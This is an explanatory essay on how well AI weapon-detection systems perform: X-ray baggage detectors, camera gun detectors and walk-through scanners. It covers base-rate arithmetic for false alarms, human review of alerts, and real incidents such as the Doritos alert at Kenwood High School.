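Detectors score very low on STCray, a dataset of 46,642 images in 21 classes whose creators deliberately varied the items' position and orientation and the amount of clutter in the bag. DERA reached an AP of only 11.7 after training on STCray's own training images, and none of the other detectors that Michael and colleagues tested scored above 12.7. Imprecise boxes don't fully explain these scores, because DERA's AP was only 19.5 even at 50% overlap, compared with 86.2 on PIDray. STCray's images may be much harder,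 or its labels may be less reliable. Either way, a detector that scores well on PIDray can score poorly on another collection of bags, even when it has trained on both.

Deliberate hiding lowers scores less than one might expect. YOLOv8's AP on PIDray was 91.1 for images with one prohibited item, 91.4 for images with several, and 79.7 for images in which someone had deliberately hidden the item. The hidden items were familiar ones that were hard to see, though, not weapons made to look like something else.

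Specialised designs have also performed poorly in later tests. Tao and colleagues reported that LIM, a module they designed for overlapping objects in X-ray images, beat the best methods of 2021. When Cani and colleagues added it to the newer YOLOv8, AP fell on all six datasets, including a drop from 89.7 to 80.0 on PIDray. Two other modules designed for X-ray images also lowered the scores on every dataset. Cani and colleagues suspect that the modules do not fit YOLOv8's architecture.

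### From one scanner to another

An airport may run a detector on a scanner that its developer never used. Scanners differ in wear and in the colour and sharpness of their images, so this is a case of distribution shift. Scores on HiXray and PIDray cannot show how much this shift affects detection because, as *X-ray illicit object detection using hybrid CNN-transformer neural network architectures* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) points out, each dataset comes from a single scanner.

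EDS was designed to test this. Its creators packed bags with ten kinds of everyday object and scanned them on three machines, and researchers train a detector on images from one machine and test it on images from another. These are the AP scores at 50% overlap for YOLOv8 and for Co-DETR, the best of the ten detectors on this test:

| Trained on scanner | Tested on scanner | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
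| 1 | 2 | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 45.4 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 58.7 | 69.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 59.0 | 70.1 |

These scores are far below those on most of the other datasets, but the comparison does not include a detector trained and tested on the same EDS scanner. Some of the difference may come from harder objects or bags, so it is unclear how much changing scanners lowers the scores.

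The rows can still be compared with each other. On the same test images from scanner 1, YOLOv8 scored 45.4 after training on scanner 2 and 58.7 after training on scanner 3. The two training sets contained almost the same number of objects (10,001 and 10,002), so the 13-point difference must come from what the training images looked like. Object size is a plausible reason. About 73% of the objects in scanner 1's images are large, compared with 54% for scanner 3 and 29% for scanner 2. If size is the cause, a developer could reduce the drop in score by rescaling the images, without collecting more.

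The choice of detector also matters. Co-DETR lost less than YOLOv8 and averaged 65.3 to YOLOv8's 54.7, but it was much slower, taking 187 milliseconds per image on the researchers' hardware compared with 7.5 for YOLOv8.

### Classes missing from the X-ray training data

Researchers test detectors on unfamiliar items by holding some classes back from training. The FSOD dataset has 20 classes, 15 for training and five for testing. Xray-PI has seven, four for training and three for testing.

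FSOD tests few-shot detection, in which a detector gets a handful of images of each new class after its main training. One approach combines these images into a prototype, a typical set of features for the class, and compares new objects with it. An authority that has seized a new type of weapon could scan it a few times and update its detectors without collecting thousands of images. The detectors could then learn to recognise the weapon sooner, but this doesn't help when the weapon first appears.

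Open-vocabulary detectors are more promising because they take the name of the class as text, as CLIP does, and need no X-ray images of it. However, they learned to link names to shapes from ordinary photographs, which look very different from X-ray images. *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP* (2024) reports that accuracy drops sharply when CLIP is applied directly to this task. Its method, OVXD, adds a small adapter that adjusts CLIP's features to X-ray images. The researchers trained it on some classes in the PIXray dataset and tested it on both those and new classes. In the examples they show, OVXD finds items from the new classes where an earlier method, BARON, finds none, but examples that researchers select themselves are weak evidence of how often a method works. Wen and colleagues also criticise OVXD for locating objects imprecisely.

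*Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision* (Garcia-Fernandez, Vaquero and colleagues, 2025) describes RAXO, a method that adapts detectors built for photographs without any training. It gives them better visual descriptions of how each class looks in an X-ray image. RAXO raised AP by an average of up to 17.0 points over the original detectors. This is a large gain, but it doesn't show how well the adapted detectors perform, because a rise from 5 to 22 and a rise from 70 to 87 are both 17 points, and only the second would be of much use at a checkpoint.

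The same researchers introduced DET-COMPASS, which covers 370 classes of object, far more than any dataset in the table of public collections. It has only 1,928 X-ray images, or about five per class. In a class with five images, each miss lowers recall by 20 percentage points. The average over all 370 classes is more informative, but there are too few images per class to show whether a detector recognises a particular kind of weapon.

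A detector that accepts any class name can still be poor at recognising objects in X-ray images, even objects from classes it trained on. Michael and colleagues trained three text-based detectors on PIDray and tested them on the same 12 classes. On the stricter measure, Grounding DINO scored 72.1, YOLO-World 37.6 and RegionCLIP 28.5. Faster R-CNN, an older detector that does not use text, scored 59.7. Grounding DINO's high score is for familiar classes and doesn't predict how well it would detect objects from a class it hadn't trained on.

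"Unseen" classes in these experiments are also usually missing only from the X-ray training images. A text-based detector has usually been trained on ordinary photographs of such objects and on their names, which may be enough for it to recognise a pistol. A weapon that has rarely been photographed is unfamiliar in both kinds of image, and the detector's user may not know what name to type. Results on hammers or power banks held back from X-ray training therefore probably overstate how well these detectors would find the weapons that worry the critics.

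Wen and colleagues' OneFocus is a multimodal model that answers questions about a scan. Some of its test questions include deceptive wrong answers that the model has to reject, which is a useful way to test look-alikes. The researchers also claim strong results on images from other sources, but OneFocus learned from 28 named classes, and questions about those classes do not test whether it can recognise an unlisted weapon.

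### Synthetic images of threats

Since real bags seldom contain weapons, researchers also make training images by inserting a scanned weapon into a scan of a harmless bag. Mixup, a common method for photographs, takes a weighted average of two pictures. Averaging is wrong for X-rays because they pass through both objects in turn. If a weapon lets through half of the rays and the objects behind it let through a quarter of the rest, 12.5% get through both, but an equal average gives 37.5%. The weapon would look too bright, and a detector might learn to look for that error instead of the weapon.

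Wen and colleagues' method, AnyContraSyn, follows the physics:

1. Take a clean scan of a single item and a scan of a bag without prohibited items.
2. Convert the brightness of each pixel to optical depth by taking the logarithm.
3. Add the two optical depths wherever the images overlap.
4. Convert the sum back to brightness.

A program chooses the position at random and checks that the whole item lies inside the bag. The researchers made 3,000 images this way, about 6% of MMXray.

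They report that the results closely match real scans in structure and brightness, but the match cannot be perfect because applying the formula to a finished colour image is an approximation. The formula is exact only for a single X-ray energy, while a scanner's source emits a range of energies and the scanner takes its colours from a look-up table.

Realistic synthetic images do not necessarily improve detection. To measure their benefit, a developer would train the same detector with and without them, then test both versions on scans of real bags from a scanner that supplied neither the weapon images nor the backgrounds. Synthetic images will probably help most with familiar weapons in unfamiliar surroundings, because one scan of a pistol can be inserted into thousands of different bags. They have the same limit as repeated photographs of a rare class, because the program can insert only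 weapons that someone has already scanned.

### 3D-printed and disguised weapons

The developers of X-ray models know about unconventional guns. *STING-BEE* (2025), which introduced STCray, cites an article on the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol. But the recent evaluations do not give a separate detection rate for such weapons. Neither MMXray nor any of the six datasets that Cani and colleagues tested has a separate class for 3D-printed guns, and Michael and colleagues report only combined scores for STCray's 21 classes.

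MMXray and the six datasets that Cani and colleagues used also have no class for disguised weapons. PIDray's hidden items come closest, but they test whether a detector can find a faint or partly covered shape, such as an ordinary knife that is hard to see. To recognise a disguised weapon, a detector needs to notice that an object with a harmless outline has the wrong contents. The drop from 91.1 to 79.7 on PIDray's hidden items is therefore not an estimate for disguised weapons, and public scores do not show how well detectors handle them.

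### What certification leaves out

Government bodies may know more. The European Civil Aviation Conference, an intergovernmental organisation, tests products against a common standard for automated detection of prohibited items. The US Transportation Security Administration tests screening equipment for American airports. Neither publishes the detection rates it requires, and US regulations on sensitive security information restrict the release of test data on such equipment. This secrecy helps keep attackers from learning which weapons a scanner misses. But it also means the public can learn from a certificate only that a product passed. Buyers and researchers without access to the results cannot check whether the test included types of weapon that were new to the developer.

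### A test that would settle the dispute

Researchers could run a first version of the missing test without new scans. PIDray has 12 classes, so they could train a detector 12 times, each time removing all images that contain one of the classes. They would then compare recall on guns between the version trained on guns and the version trained without them. Any alarm on the item should count, even with the wrong label, because a gun marked as a hammer would still lead someone to open the bag. Both versions would need to have the same number of false alarms on harmless bags, because otherwise a detector could do well on unfamiliar items by flagging nearly everything.

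This would show how a detector performs when a whole class is missing from its training data. The critics worry more often about a missing type within a class, and testing that requires an independent laboratory with a secret collection of weapons. The laboratory could choose 20 types that the developer's training data covers and 20 that it does not, matched for size. It would scan each in ten different bags, on machines the developer had not used, along with several thousand harmless bags.

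That gives 200 scans in each group. If true recall were 90% on familiar types and 80% on unfamiliar ones, 200 independent scans per group would reveal the difference about four times out of five. But ten scans of the same pistol are not independent, because a detector that misses it once will tend to miss it again. Adding more types would therefore help more than adding more bags. The laboratory could publish recall for both groups and the false-alarm rate without naming the weapons or releasing the scans.

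## How many alarms are real when weapons are rare?

To work out what share of a detector's alarms will be real, a buyer needs to know how common weapons are, as well as the detector's recall and false-alarm rate. At a school or a subway station, where weapons are rare, that share can be tiny even with a good detector. People disagree about how much this matters.

Vendors argue that too many alarms are better than too few. Omnilert, whose software searches security-camera footage for guns, says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", according to WMAR's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. The company was responding to a lawsuit over a bag of chips that its software flagged in October 2025 at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, where police with their guns drawn approached four students. Critics reply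 that false alarms harm the people they flag and take up attention that staff need for real ones. In a 2022 Vice report, copied in the AI Incident Database, a principal called the day her school started using walk-through scanners "probably the least safe day". Safety officers were searching almost every child instead of watching the halls and the other entrances.

### From prevalence to precision

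Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of weapons, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Out of $N$ items, the detector raises $\pi r N$ real alarms and $(1-\pi) f N$ false ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The odds that an alarm is real are therefore the odds that any item is a weapon, multiplied by $r/f$. A better detector can raise $r/f$, but it does not change how many people carry weapons.

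The fifth detector that Olmos and colleagues built in Granada found all 304 pistols in their test and raised 57 false alarms on the 304 other pictures. Its recall was 100% and its false-alarm rate 18.75%, so $r/f$ is 5.33. Half of the test pictures showed a pistol, which gives odds of 5.33 to 1 and a precision of 84%. The same detector would do much worse where pistols are rare:

| Images that show a pistol | False alarms per real alarm | Precision |
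|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.19 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | 5.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 375 | 0.27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,875 | 0.05% |

In the last row, only about one alarm in 1,900 is real. For half the alarms to be real at that prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 18.75% to about 0.01% with no loss of recall.

The true prevalence of weapons is hard to establish. Evolv, an American company that makes walk-through scanners, claims to have screened 350 million people in 2022 and found 176,000 weapons, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). That is about one weapon per 2,000 people. The figures are the company's own, cover stadiums as well as schools, and leave out any weapons the scanners missed. The share of camera images that show a gun must be far lower, because people who carry one rarely hold it in view.

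The Granada detector's perfect recall on the test pictures did not carry over to video either. In seven low-quality clips, six of them from well-known films, it found 889 of 1,923 visible pistols (46%) and marked 91 other things as pistols. A detector also cannot find a gun that stays out of the cameras' view. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate and then himself while Omnilert's software was running. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the company confirmed that he had not shown the gun in view of the cameras that used the software. Recall on pictures of visible guns therefore overstates the share of armed people that a camera system will find.

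### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

Low precision does not prove that somebody set the threshold badly. Suppose a missed weapon costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$, and a particular item has probability $p$ of being a weapon. Staying silent has an expected cost of $pM$, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. The alarm is worth raising when the first is larger, which means when

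$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm for any item with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being a weapon. This threshold would still be right even if nearly all the alarms were false. This is the strongest form of the vendors' argument, and its arithmetic is correct.

The probability $p$ must be correct for the setting where the system is used, but a classifier's scores reflect the mix of classes in its training data. If half of the training pictures showed weapons but only one in 10,000 items is a weapon in deployment, the true odds are the classifier's odds divided by 9,999, so a score of 99% corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. The table gives the threshold to use at that prevalence, assuming the classifier's probabilities are accurate for its training mix.

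| A miss is as bad as | Raise the alarm if the true probability exceeds | Threshold on the classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 0.99% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.10% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.01% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 false alarms | 0.001% | 9.1% |

The weak point in the argument is $F$, which depends on what happens after the alarm. If a trained person glances at a picture and dismisses it, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If armed police arrive, someone might be killed. One threshold cannot suit both responses, so a sensible system would use a low threshold for asking a person to look and a much higher one for calling the police. Omnilert defends only the low threshold in its statement.

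$F$ also changes as alarms multiply. Each bag search takes an officer away from a door, but by the hundredth search of the morning there may be nobody left to cover for him, and staff who have seen a hundred false alarms may search less carefully. More alarms can therefore lead to more missed weapons, an effect the formula leaves out because it treats every item separately. The principal's account shows only that this can happen, and how large the effect is in schools is an open question.

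### Waiting for several frames

A camera films the same object many times, so a system can wait for several detections in a row. Olmos and colleagues required five. If the errors in different frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 18.75% would fall to

$$0.1875^5 \approx 0.00023$$

or about 0.02%. With one pistol in 10,000 scenes and perfect recall, there would be 2.3 false alarms for each real one instead of 1,875.

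Even that would be a lot of alarms for a camera that runs all day. The Granada detector processes 5.3 frames a second, or about 153,000 in an eight-hour day. A run of five false detections can start at any frame, so if errors were independent, each camera would produce about 29 such runs a day.

A phone held like a pistol looks like one in frame after frame, so the detector's errors are not all independent. Suppose 1% of harmless scenes contain a look-alike that the detector flags in every frame, and the remaining errors are independent. The false-alarm rate over five frames is then about 1.02%, or 102 false alarms per real one, and waiting for fifty frames would only reduce that to 100.

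The same correlation also helps recall. If errors were independent, a detector with 46% recall per frame would detect a pistol in all of any given five frames only 2% of the time. In practice, a detector that recognises a pistol in one frame will usually recognise it in the next. Olmos and colleagues tested their five-frame rule on 30 scenes from the seven clips, and the alarm went off in 27. In the other three, the picture was dark or low in contrast, or the pistol moved very fast or was in the background. They report an average time to alarm of 0.2 seconds, which is probably video time, since the detector needs nearly a second to process five frames.

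All 30 scenes contained a pistol that a human viewer could see clearly. The result therefore measures recall (90%) under good conditions and does not measure how many false alarms the rule prevents.

The later *MULTICAST* system uses one detector to search the whole frame and a second, of a different design, to check the area around anything the first finds. After five confirmed frames in a row, a third network predicts where the gun will be next. If the first detector then stops detecting the gun, the second searches the predicted area. The system has several alarm levels. A single confirmed frame calls for a human check, and only the top level calls for an immediate response.

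Olmos and colleagues recorded ten short videos with home security cameras, five with a handgun and five with situations likely to cause a false alarm. These are the numbers of videos in which each system raised the alarm:

| System | Five videos with a handgun | Five videos without |
|---|---|---|
| Single-frame detector | 5 | 4 |
| *MULTICAST*, older second detector | 4 | 1 |
| *MULTICAST*, newer second detector | 4 | 0 |

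The paper describes this as 80% fewer false alarms because the number of gun-free videos with a false alarm fell from four of the five to none. But a system that raises a false alarm in 45% of such videos would still have a 5% chance of raising none in five. After the change, the system also detected one fewer of the five handguns.

The researchers distinguish false detections that flicker on and off from persistent ones, such as those caused by a glass and a mobile phone. Checking more frames with the same detector would not have removed these two, but the second detector rejected both, so adding one can help with look-alikes. It helps less when both detectors make the same mistakes, which is a risk here because they were trained on the same pictures of pistols. On footage of two real robberies, one in a restaurant and one at a jeweller's, *MULTICAST* cut false detections from 304 to 160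 and raised the number of handguns found from 145 to 180. It still missed 60% of the 448 that were visible.

### Walk-through scanners in Baltimore and New York

The largest public counts of alarms come from scanners that do not use cameras. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry. The objects it confuses with weapons differ from those a camera does (a laptop, say, instead of a thermometer), but with both, the share of alarms that are real falls as weapons become rarer.

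Baltimore's city school district, which is separate from the county district that uses Omnilert, tried Evolv's scanners in six schools in 2023 and later installed them in 27. The New York police tested the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024.

| Site | People scanned | Alerts | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, six schools, 2023 | 73,000 | 17,500 (24%) | 10 |
| Baltimore, 27 schools, 2025–26 | 14,000 a day | About 4,200 a day (30%) | One BB gun by January |
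| New York subway, 2024 | 2,749 | 130 (4.7%) | 12 knives |

WYPR's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* (2023) reports that 1% of alerts in the first trial were real, but ten out of 17,500 is 0.06%, or one in 1,750. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that nearly all the alerts at the 27 schools were for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers, and that the scanners found no weapons in the previous school year.

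The district's chief of staff, Allison Perkins-Cohen, suggested that the scanners find few weapons because they deter students from bringing them. The numbers are consistent with this. The 27 schools would have found about two weapons a day at the 2023 trial's rate of one per 7,300 scans. But students already walked through metal detectors every morning before the district bought the scanners, so any deterrence may not be new. The six trial schools may have been unusual, or the district may have counted weapons differently. The count would also be low if the scanners missed weapons, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

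In WYPR's report, Tricia Lawrence, principal of the city's largest high school, said that staff had to search nearly every student's bag with the old metal detectors. An alert rate of 30% means fewer searches, which is an improvement as long as the scanner does not miss weapons that searching every bag would have found. In a district survey of 560 students, 62% said their waits were much shorter with Evolv. But Camille Coffey of the Baltimore Student Union objected that constant suspicion over a Chromebook or an eyeglass case was becoming "sort of traumatizing" for students.

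In New York the scanners gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal weapons or permitted tools such as pocket knives, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. If all 12 count as weapons, precision was 9%, and if none do, it was zero.

The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers in court, called the result "objectively a failure" in its *Statement on Mayor Adams' Failed Subway Gun Detection System Pilot* (2024). The false alarms are a fair criticism, but finding no guns is weak evidence against the scanners. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be a 76% chance that none of 2,749 riders did. The trial was far too small to measure recall on guns, so it could not have shown that the scanners work either.

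### The Utica stabbing and the settlement with Evolv

In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv's scanners and later stabbed a classmate with it. The Intercept (2023) reports that the scanners had earlier mistaken a seven-year-old's lunch box for a bomb. The district replaced the scanners in its high schools, at a cost of $250,000, but kept them in its lower schools. Brian Nolan, the acting superintendent, said staff there later recovered three knives from students, none of them because of a scanner.

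Before the replacement, school officials had tried a more sensitive setting, which doubled the false-alarm rate to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Suppose one person in 2,000 carries a weapon and the new setting raises recall from 60% to 80% (invented figures, since nobody has published the real ones). For every 10,000 people, the scanner would find one more weapon and raise about 2,500 more false alarms. The change is worth making if missing a weapon is worse than 2,500 needless bag searches. Many parents would accept that trade, but searching half of the students would remove most of the speed advantage the school paid for.

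The Utica case became part of a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising. The agency alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had falsely claimed that its scanners detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and are more accurate than metal detectors. According to Commissioner Ferguson's summary of the central allegation, the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, but more sensitive settings raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 50%.

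Under its settlement with the FTC, Evolv may no longer make misleading claims about its detectors' accuracy, and it had to let certain school customers cancel their contracts. WRTV's *FTC settles with weapon detector maker used at schools, stadiums* reports that the company disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on whether they were true.

Evolv's products do find weapons. Undark mentions a student arrested in January 2025 after a loaded gun turned up in his backpack, and WSB-TV's *DeKalb County credits weapon detection system with stopping weapon* describes a 2026 find at a Georgia high school, where the company's bag scanner alerted staff. Besides the miss in Utica, two men carried firearms past Evolv's scanners into the Melbourne Cricket Ground in 2025, according to ArcaMax. These cases show that recall is above zero and below 100%, but they can't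 be used to estimate it more closely.

### The Hempfield trial

Changing the sensor does not remove look-alikes. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, sells a system called Wi-AI that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for hidden weapons. Small sensors near the entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb the radio waves, and software searches the measurements for patterns typical of a weapon. In March 2026, CurvePoint announced a contract to cover four doors at another Pennsylvania school and said that the system "detects both concealed and visible threats" (CurvePoint, 2026).

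Hempfield Area High School, also in Pennsylvania, had been testing the system since installation began in December 2025. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* reports that the school had planned to introduce it in late September 2026. The school switched the system off instead. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Wi-AI confused binders, metal water bottles and battery packs with weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but Superintendent Mark Holtzman said the result was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed conditions in the building and said that Hempfield had been a test site and that the company was not supporting any operational deployments.

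The 95% accuracy target would have been a poor one anyway, because accuracy combines missed weapons with false alarms, and when weapons are rare it depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. If one student in 10,000 carries a weapon, a system that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, but it is as useless as the program that always answers "phone". A system with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate is only 95% accurate but far more useful, although just one in about 527 of its alarms would be real. In a school of 1,000 students, it would flag about 50 harmless students every morning.

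### What vendors would need to publish

The figures vendors publish are mostly counts of successes. ZeroEyes, which like Omnilert searches camera footage, told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Calculating precision would also require the total number of alarms, and calculating recall would require the number of guns the system missed. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company has released little data on either kind of error. In their lawsuit, the Kenwood students cite an inspector general's report that found more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County were false (UA.News, *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*).

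A buyer could work out precision and choose a threshold if vendors published these figures for each sensitivity setting and each kind of site:

- how many people or bags the system screened, or how many hours of video
- how many alarms it raised, both before and after any human review
- how many of those alarms were for real weapons, by type, with a definition of "weapon" that says whether a pocket knife or a BB gun counts
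- how many planted weapons it found in tests, by type, including types missing from its training data
- how many weapons got past it and turned up later

False alarms are easy to count, since there are 14,000 entries in a single morning in Baltimore. Recall is harder to measure because real weapons are too rare and nobody knows how many the system has missed, so testers have to carry weapons through themselves. If the system caught the weapon in all of 300 independent attempts, they could be 95% confident that its recall on weapons of that kind was above 99%.

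It also matters who runs the test. Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as fully independent. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, the company had helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its test results, but neither of the two main requirements Ferguson lists requires the company to publish any.

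Public bodies could publish some of the missing data on false alarms. Maryland has begun a two-year study of weapon detection in its middle and high schools, but the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says that state law protects information about individual schools and districts, so the published reports will omit it. Statewide totals, broken down by type of system and sensitivity setting, would still let a buyer compare false-alarm rates without identifying any school.

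## Do human reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes?

Companies that sell gun-detection software argue that it doesn't always need to be right, because trained people look at every alert before anyone calls the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how this works at Omnilert. The software scores each object that might be a gun, and the company's own monitoring staff review those that score above a threshold. They pass alerts on to the school's security staff, who decide whether to involve the police. ZeroEyes works in a similar way. It told Undark that the screens in its operations centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun.

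This division of labour is sensible because the software can monitor thousands of cameras at once, which no team of guards could do, and a person can use knowledge that the classifier lacks, such as that someone eating from an object is probably not holding a pistol. After the false alarm over a bag of chips at Kenwood High School, Omnilert pointed out to WMAR that the school's safety staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes, and said this was exactly why human review matters.

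The argument depends on reviewers recognising real guns when the software flags them, and on their making different mistakes from the software's.

### What a second check can and cannot do

Suppose the software flags a share $r$ of weapons and a share $f$ of harmless objects. Reviewers then approve a share $h$ of the flagged weapons and a share $g$ of the flagged harmless objects. For the whole system,

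$$\text{recall} = r\,h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = f\,g$$

With $r$ = 80%, $f$ = 5%, $h$ = 95% and $g$ = 4%, human review lowers recall from 80% to 76% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2%. The reviewers dismiss 24 of every 25 false alarms and one in 20 real ones, a trade-off most schools would accept. The odds that an alarm is real become about 24 times as high.

But $h$ cannot exceed 1, so reviewers who see only flagged images can never raise recall. They can dismiss a thermometer mistaken for a gun, but if the classifier gives an unusual pistol a low score, they never see the image. An airport officer who looks at every scan can find weapons that the software missed, but has to check thousands of scans of bags that contain none.

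### People miss rare things too

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Later studies found similar or higher miss rates. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

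Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, cites experiments that found it in radiologists and US Transportation Security Administration officers. Even rarer targets are harder to find. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed data from a mobile phone game in which players search X-ray images of bags. The players missed most of the items that appeared in fewer than about 0.15% of bags.

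Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that someone who has answered "nothing here" hundreds of times begins, out of habit, to give that answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded instead that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts.

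Drifting attention and hasty answers cannot fully explain why people miss rare targets, because people also miss the rarer of two targets more often when they look for both in the same session. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* points out that both causes should affect both targets, and it also found this difference in its own experiment. A security reviewer who regularly sees ordinary pistols could therefore still overlook an unusual one, so human review would be weakest on the same weapons that the classifier tends to miss.

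Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That change added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* examined a related idea, adding images known to contain a target, and found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

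People who review alerts may miss fewer guns than these experiments suggest. Volunteers in Wolfe's experiment had to find a tool among other objects, whereas an alert shows the reviewer where to look. Guns are also less rare in the images a reviewer sees, because the software discards nearly all the images without them. If the laboratory figures did apply, reviewers who missed 7% of the guns flagged by the software would reduce the system's recall from, say, 80% to 74%, and reviewers who missed 30% would reduce it to 56%.

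Covert tests at airports produced much worse results. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had carried banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives baggage screeners a miss rate as high as 95%, which appears to come from this report. That figure is misleading as a measure of human search because the tests covered the whole checkpoint and did not separate failures by the machine, the person at the screen and the officer who searched the tester. In at least one case, the machine raised an alarm but the search that followed found nothing.

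### Mistaking a tool for a gun

People also mistake other objects for guns, and the mistake can depend on whose face they have just seen. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), Payne showed volunteers a black or a white face for a fifth of a second, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and asked them to press a key for "gun" or "tool". When they could take their time, they made few mistakes but recognised guns faster after a black face. In a second experiment, volunteers had half a second to answer, and they mistook tools for guns more often after a black face than after a white one.

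Someone who reviews alerts has more than half a second and sees a person holding the object instead of a face flashed beforehand, so we can't infer much about the size of the effect in reviewers from the size of Payne's. The role of time is more relevant, because vendors advertise speed. Undark reports that capturing the image, validating it and sending officers supposedly takes less than five seconds in total. A reviewer who has to decide that quickly has no time to watch what the person does next.

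The experiments also mean that even if a classifier flagged black and white students equally often, a hurried reviewer could still approve more of the alerts about black students.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting for a ride home with three friends after football practice. All four are black. Their coach had given them bags of Doritos, and Allen was holding his when a camera running Omnilert's software filmed him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times from 7:04 to 7:17 and reports the arrival of the police. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes the students' complaint, which gives the dispatch time.

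| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Police did not cancel their response at 7:17 because the precinct believed someone had just reported a person with a weapon. Officers handcuffed and searched the four students and found no gun.

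The people who saw the image disagreed about what it showed. Omnilert's staff saw it first and approved it. The company's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, said it closely resembled a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system*. He added that most people would still take it for a gun even if they knew it wasn't one, according to a Croatian report of his remarks, Dalmacija Danas' *AI zamijenio čips za pištolj, teško naoružana policija okružila učenika*. The officials who cancelled the alert evidently did not take it for a gun. Allen thought it looked like a bag of chips when an officer showed him the picture.

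The school's principal opened the alert on her phone, watched the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner quotes its report. The principal told investigators that she noticed the alert had been cancelled only after she had spoken to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. According to UA.News, the report also says that the principal had received no training on Omnilert, and that her message described the object as something that "might not" be a weapon.

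Trained staff took two minutes to correct a mistake that both the software and Omnilert's own reviewers had made. But the notification had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, and one of them could restart the response without knowing that others had stopped it.

Extra reviewers reduce false alarms only if all of them have to agree before anyone sends the police. If any one of them can do it alone, each extra recipient adds a risk. Suppose each of 15 people has a 1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert. The chance that at least one does so is

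$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

or 14%. The district's rules called for the safer arrangement, since only its safety department was supposed to notify the police and everyone else received alerts for awareness. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get them, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year.

### The bag or the hand?

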